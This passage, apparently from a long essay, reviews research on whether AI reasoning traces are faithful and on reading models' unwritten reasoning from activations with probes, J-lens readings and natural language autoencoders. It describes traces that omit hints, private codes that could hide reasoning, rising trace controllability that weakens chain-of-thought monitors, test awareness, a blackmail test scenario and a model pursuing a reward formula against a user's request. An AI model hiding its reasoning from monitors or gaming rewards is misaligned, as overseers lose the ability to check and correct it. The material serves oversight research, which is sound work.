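The models trained on lightly shuffled traces and on traces from other problems never produced a valid trace. Light shuffling didn't make the first group's answers worse, probably because a slightly garbled sentence still contains most of the information needed for the next step. The models trained on other problems' traces correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations while writing about different quantities, so they must have done the real calculation in their activations. On long problems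 they did hardly better than "0", as one would expect if a calculation too deep for a forward pass requires usable text.

Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace can be a faithful record of a mistake that happened to give the right answer. In the manatee problem, two different quantities both equal 21, so a model that used the wrong one would still get the right answer. The models were also tiny and were trained only on these problems, unlike models that first learn to write from human text. The experiment does establish that a correct answer is poor evidence of a valid trace once problems differ from those in training.

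### Words as stored state

The shuffled traces bear on whether a trace's words mean the same thing to the model as they do to people. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that readers misunderstand what these words are for. They see the tokens of a trace as state, or information a process stores so that it can continue, rather than as an explanation of what the process has done.

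One analogy compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, do several sums mentally for each one, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else knows. An onlooker who read the board as ordinary English might misunderstand it.

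Their other example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, the program multiplies the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, and adds the products:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1.

The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list contains none of the multiplication. A reader could go wrong about it in two ways:

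- The list may be incomplete. A different program might calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second, giving 1, 5, 42.
- The list may be in a private code. A program could add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten from everything it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well.

This agrees with Peirce's view that a thought's meaning lies in how later thoughts use it. A token's meaning to the model depends on how later forward passes use it. A person who reads the same token by the rules of English supplies their own interpretant, which may not match the model's.

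But the contrast between state and explanation is too sharp. The woman wrote "366 = 52 weeks + 2" so as not to forget it, but the note also records part of her method. If someone changes 14 to 15 in the Catalan list and the program then produces 44, we know that 42 depended on the 14, even if we don't know how. Levy and colleagues also write as if the tokens were never a faithful explanation, but the evidence shows only that they are often unfaithful.

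The possibility of a private code also does not show that models use one. The paraphrasing test can reveal whether a model still relies on the ordinary meanings of its words. Models' wording may have drifted a little from those meanings. On one set of coding tasks, OpenAI found Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous than its predecessor's, but did not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

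### Tasks that need the trace

Other researchers have found traces more trustworthy than the hint experiments suggest. Du and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues (2025) and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, both observed that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Emmons and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

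The limit on opaque serial depth helps explain this, because a reader has a chance of finding any intermediate result that the model had to write out. Following a hint takes very little computation, since the model only has to pick the suggested option, so the hint experiments mostly test influences that a model has the least need to write down.

Two further results support this. In Du and colleagues' data, responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier school problems did so less often. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's traces and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. This monitor generally did better when the traces were longer, and much better with traces than with actions and final answers alone. Astra's traces were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's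 at most lengths, but the gap was smaller for longer traces. Most of the gap arose because Astra tended to write short traces, some of them empty or nearly so.

The two bodies of evidence are largely compatible because one concerns whether the model needs the trace and the other concerns whether the trace is complete. A model may be unable to do a task without writing and still leave out something its answer depended on. For example, it may need 500 tokens to narrow a physics problem down to two possible answers and then choose between them because of a hint. If it doesn't mention the hint, the trace is still necessary and informative about the physics, but it omits the reason for the final choice.

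Puduppully and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Their models' traces became less valid as the problems got longer, although models most need to write out their reasoning on long problems. However, those problems were also longer than any in the models' training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

The reassurance also applies to fewer tasks than it used to. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without a written trace than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A model of late 2026 may therefore write little or nothing while solving a problem that a model of 2025 could solve only by writing out its working.

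Developers might be able to make models depend more on their traces. Jia and colleagues tried this with small models, including one that learned arithmetic from prompts containing "a Stanford professor's" guess, which was right three times out of four. In one version of their method, the researchers stopped the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt during updates to the model, so the updates favoured answers reached through the trace. The traces of models trained with these methods showed more of the shortcuts the models took, and in some settings the models followed wrong hints less often. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the method's effect on the most capable models is still unknown.

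### Traces written to order

A trace is better evidence if the model has little control over how it is written. Researchers measure this control by giving a model a problem and an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lower-case letters or to avoid the word "chromosome" when the question is about genetics. The model's controllability is the percentage of traces that follow the instruction.

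At first, models were very bad at controlling their written reasoning when asked. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study of more than 13 leading models, most of which succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. They were much better at following similar instructions in their final answers. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the term "XOR", used it several times, noted its mistake, and then used it four more times. OpenAI took the low scores as a good sign, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning when asked is unlikely to be able to disguise it.

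OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Longer traces are harder to control, so it is important to compare traces of similar length. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a problem about decaying particles. All three solved it, but only Astra followed the instruction.

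It is unclear why controllability rose during Astra's training. In the earlier study, reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's traces, and it does not attribute the rise to Astra's design. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without a trace. The two could well be connected, since a model that does not need its trace to reach the answer can more easily write the trace however someone requests.

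A model with high controllability can still produce a faithful trace. Astra's working on the particle problem was correct and easy to follow despite the odd capitals, and most of the instructions concerned style or vocabulary rather than the content of the reasoning. The models were also told to shape their traces, so the scores do not measure how often they do so unasked. But because of these scores, readers no longer have the assurance they had in early 2026 that models wrote their traces as they did because they could hardly write them any other way.

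Monitoring models by their reasoning traces has since become less reliable again in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to an OpenAI summary quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had said in September that it was looking into alternatives, including monitors that use a model's activations.

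## Reading unwritten reasoning from a model's internal states

A monitor that uses activations has to turn long lists of numbers into a statement about what the model is doing, and nobody has a dictionary for them. The reader of Peirce's coded text is in a similar position. The reader first tries "e" for the most common character. The next three characters make up about 8½, 8 and 7½ per cent of the text, close to the frequencies of t, a and s in English. With these four letters in place, the reader can fill in the rest, and the result makes sense if the reader tolerates some misspelling.

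Peirce held that this inference requires a fairly long text, and that any other solution the reader knows of counts against the first. A coded message of three different characters could stand for "cat", "dog" or any other word with three different letters. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but nearly all of them turn a long text into nonsense. The mathematician Claude Shannon calculated in 1949 that about 30 letters usually leave only one key that gives sensible English.

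The key also has to be simple. If the reader may use a new key for every character, they can turn any coded text into any message of the same length, so a sensible result is no evidence that the decoding is correct. Tolerating misspellings also weakens the evidence, though less, because more keys then produce an acceptable message.

Inferences from outward facts to unexpressed thought follow this pattern. The hypothesis that the woman with the leap year counted through the days is a key to her response times. It is probably right if it fits many of her answers without adjustment and no other hypothesis about her method fits them as well.

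### Probes, lenses and descriptions

Researchers have three main ways of reading activations. Each starts with the activations for one token at one layer.

| Method | What it produces | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one piece of information that the researcher chose | Whether the scores are right for new texts |
| J-lens | A ranked list of words | Whether exchanging one word's pattern for another's changes the answer as expected |
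| Natural language autoencoder | A description several sentences long | Whether a second model can rebuild the activations from the description |

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains probes with an imaginary network that has only three activations. A researcher averages these activations over many texts about cats and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To test a new text, the researcher multiplies its activations by these averages and adds the results. A text with activations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.48 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.585, whereas one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores only 0.08. Researchers often subtract the average for other subjects first, so that the probe responds to cats and not to text in general. A probe takes little compute and is simple to interpret, but it detects only what a researcher has chosen to look for.

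The J-lens does not need a question. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get one table per layer. The reading is then

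word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)),

where *h* is the activations, *J* is the table for their layer, "norm" rescales the result, *W* is the table the model itself uses to score its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that such activations generally dispose the model to say, now or later. Because the same table has to work for every text, the key stays simple.

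When a model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the reading at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. In the list read from its activations, 21 reached the top first, then 42 at a deeper layer, and 49 only in the final layers. Another model was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. It wrote only that sentence, but the reading contained "nine" and then "seven".

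These readings don't support the language claim, because the J-lens can only output words from the model's vocabulary. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the reading included the English word "big", and they suggested that the model in some sense thinks in English. But the lens would either show the information as a word or miss it, whatever form it took in the model.

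The paper's title refers to a theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens detects something significant in models, whether or not they resemble the brain in this way.

A list of words also leaves out how the words go together, since "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives the activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that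 let the second rebuild them accurately. The score is

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

The score is zero if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average, and one if it rebuilds the activations perfectly. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even in English, because the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The finished descriptions seem to rely on ordinary meanings, since paraphrasing or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

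The descriptions have led researchers to facts they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is better evidence that the descriptions are accurate than how plausible they sound.

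### Changing an activation to see what follows

A reading may make sense even if what it describes had no effect on the answer. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations. The J-lens researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" by measuring how strongly each word's pattern was present and swapping the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The model then answered "6" instead of "8". This is the same kind of change as replacing 366 days with 365 in the leap-year example, but made in a real model.

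They repeated the test with 50 questions that each depended on an unstated intermediate step. Exchanging the intermediate changed the answer to match in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediates took effect about 17 per cent earlier in depth than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had the answer. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained part of the pattern for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

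A reading should also hold up when the question changes, just as the man who believed that all men are fallible should have said that Aristotle's cook was fallible. Exchanging "France" for "China" inside a model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 when the exchange was made at double strength. Most failures involved words that the lens had found only weakly present. The model may have used the information in a form that the lens does not detect.

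Researchers can also intervene by editing an autoencoder's description. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". When they instead replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones, nothing changed.

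Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

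### Information that is present but unused

A probe can detect information that a model stores but does not use, and the J-lens can mislead in the same way. In an experiment with short Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the researchers asked the model to do. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence in the middle. So "Spanish" in a reading shows that the information is there, but not that the model's next word depends on that pattern.

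Conversely, a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that the model isn't using the information that word expresses. When a model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the reading until the researchers asked for the count.

The patterns the lens can read make up at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and its output for the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Yet these readable patterns seem to matter a great deal for reasoning in several steps. The researchers used probes to find the full pattern for an unstated intermediate result, then split it into the part the lens could read and the rest. Swapping only the readable part changed the model's answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per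 cent when the researchers also held the readable part fixed.

In another experiment, they removed the ten strongest word patterns from each token's activations over a range of layers. The model could still classify text and recall simple facts, but it failed nearly all the questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

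### Descriptions that are fluent but false

Autoencoders often produce false statements about the text a model is reading. For instance, when a model read about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than those about details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Further training did not noticeably reduce the share of false statements.

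Anyone can check these statements against the text, but not statements about what the model is thinking, which may be more or less accurate than the others. The copy that writes the descriptions is a complete language model, so its key is far more complicated than the single table of a J-lens. It might guess a plausible train of thought from a small clue, as Nisbett and Wilson believed people do when they explain their own choices.

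Implausible descriptions are also hard to dismiss. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is unlikely to be a true account of the model's computation, but the researchers did not call it false because they could not rule out that it was true.

To test descriptions that nobody could check directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method close to Peirce's. They wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief, so they varied circumstances that should affect it:

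- They compared tests with ordinary use. Descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected one. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 2 out of 50, and both of those sessions were about designing tests.
- They rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests. The descriptions then mentioned testing less often, or no more often than before.
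- They pushed the activations towards or away from a pattern connected with being tested, and the descriptions changed accordingly.

A belief that the model did not write down would explain all three results. The results do not show how strong the belief was, and a description that mentions testing might mean only that the model had recognised wording common in tests.

### When two descriptions fit

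The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that rival interpretations can pass every possible test. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". It could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because whoever points to a rabbit also points to its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and a different translation of those words could make the answer fit "undetached rabbit part". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

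Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but found this less troubling. An interpreter who assigns different meanings to a speaker's words can compensate by assigning the speaker different beliefs. He compared these alternative interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperatures.

This comparison works well for some rival readings of activations. If the pattern for "spider" stood for undetached spider parts, the model would still answer "8", so someone predicting its answers would not need to choose between the readings. The two readings of Opus 4.6's activations, however, predict different behaviour. If the model believes it is being tested, it should behave accordingly when someone announces a test in everyday language, but not if it has only recognised wording typical of tests. An experimenter can look for cases like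 this, as with the cook and the horse, but some rival readings may predict the same behaviour in every case anyone thinks to try.

A researcher who can inspect every activation has much more evidence than Quine's linguist, but may still find several explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search systematically for explanations. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the network's causal structure. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated, so such a match alone doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

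Researchers can respond by allowing only simple translations, but this sometimes leaves more than one answer. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the concepts in the same model and got different results. There may still be natural units to find. According to *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in one model have one main function. If he is right, researchers have a reason to prefer explanations in terms of those functions. But one belief might involve many neurons, so knowing the function of each would not be enough to determine what the model believes.

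### Logging what a system believes

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to work out what an AI system believes and wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed interpreting such systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a proposition, for example that it is hot outside. He called the main challenge "thought logging", which means building a system that records the relevant attitudes of an AI system over time. For the leap-year question, a log might read:

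1. Goal: to name the last weekday of the year.
2. Belief: the year has 366 days.
3. Belief: two days are left over after 52 weeks.
4. Belief: the year ends on a Tuesday.

None of the three methods produces such a log. A probe or a lens may find "366" in the activations without showing whether the model believes that the year has 366 days, is considering the possibility, or has read that someone else believes it. Krista Lawlor's example of Katherine, who finds herself thinking "have another", raises the same difficulty about silent words. An autoencoder's description can name an attitude, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but researchers cannot check that kind of statement against the text.

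Davidson's problem would also apply to a log, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same behavior. Opus 4.6 might have given an even number because it wanted the reward and believed that even numbers earned it. It might instead have wanted to please whoever wrote its instructions and believed that this person preferred even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" should produce more odd numbers in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need a case in which the formula rewards something other than what its author clearly wants.

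### Whether a monitor can rely on the readings

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues used the J-lens to look for unfaithful traces. They compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same questions, found which words in the readings distinguished the two at each layer and stage of the trace, and trained a simple classifier on the differences. In one model, the readings from unfaithful traces tended to lose words connected to the question's context early and to contain more words connected to explaining and reporting.

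Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful traces and the share of unfaithful traces that a method classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Over five sets of questions, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternatives. A language model that judged Qwen3's traces from the text alone averaged about 0.58. A probe on the last token of the trace scored 0.819 on one set but only 0.517 on another, so a good result on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

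A score of 0.75 is a real improvement, but it would still mean many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful and the classifier is right about three-quarters of each kind, it will flag 75 unfaithful traces and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four alarms will be false.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

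Autoencoders take a lot of compute to run because they generate about 500 tokens for every token they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sampled 50 tokens from each transcript in their study of test awareness. In one test, where the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions of the sampled tokens revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's own text did.

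On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months over a full account of how models work (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change of priorities a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

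The measurements support this caution. An investigator can use a reading to decide where to look, as happened with the Russian answers, and then seek other evidence. A monitor that has to decide immediately whether to stop a model can't wait for that evidence.

### What success would mean for the evidence claim

Even perfect reading of activations would be consistent with the claim that people can know thought only by inference from outward facts. Activations are outward facts, since a developer can record them. Concluding from them that "the model has worked out that the animal is a spider" requires a hypothesis. The reason to accept that hypothesis is that it explains the model's answers and the effects of changing its activations. Peirce described this kind of hypothetical reasoning, and researchers also use it when they decode a person's silent speech from electrodes.

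Success would not prove the evidence claim either, because the claim also covers what thinkers know about themselves. In one J-lens experiment relevant to self-knowledge, researchers added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to a model's activations for the user's message. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. In most trials the model named the right word, which it could not have inferred from the text of the conversation. If this was knowledge, the model had knowledge of its own internal state that did not come from outward facts, which Peirce denied that people can have.

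A less generous explanation is that the added pattern produced the right answer much as a pinch produces an "ouch". The J-lens picks out patterns that dispose a model to say particular words, and the researchers added one of these patterns before giving the model a chance to name a word. The model did not say "lightning" at other points in its reply, so the pattern did more than make the word likelier everywhere. But a disposition to say a word when someone asks for one would also explain that.
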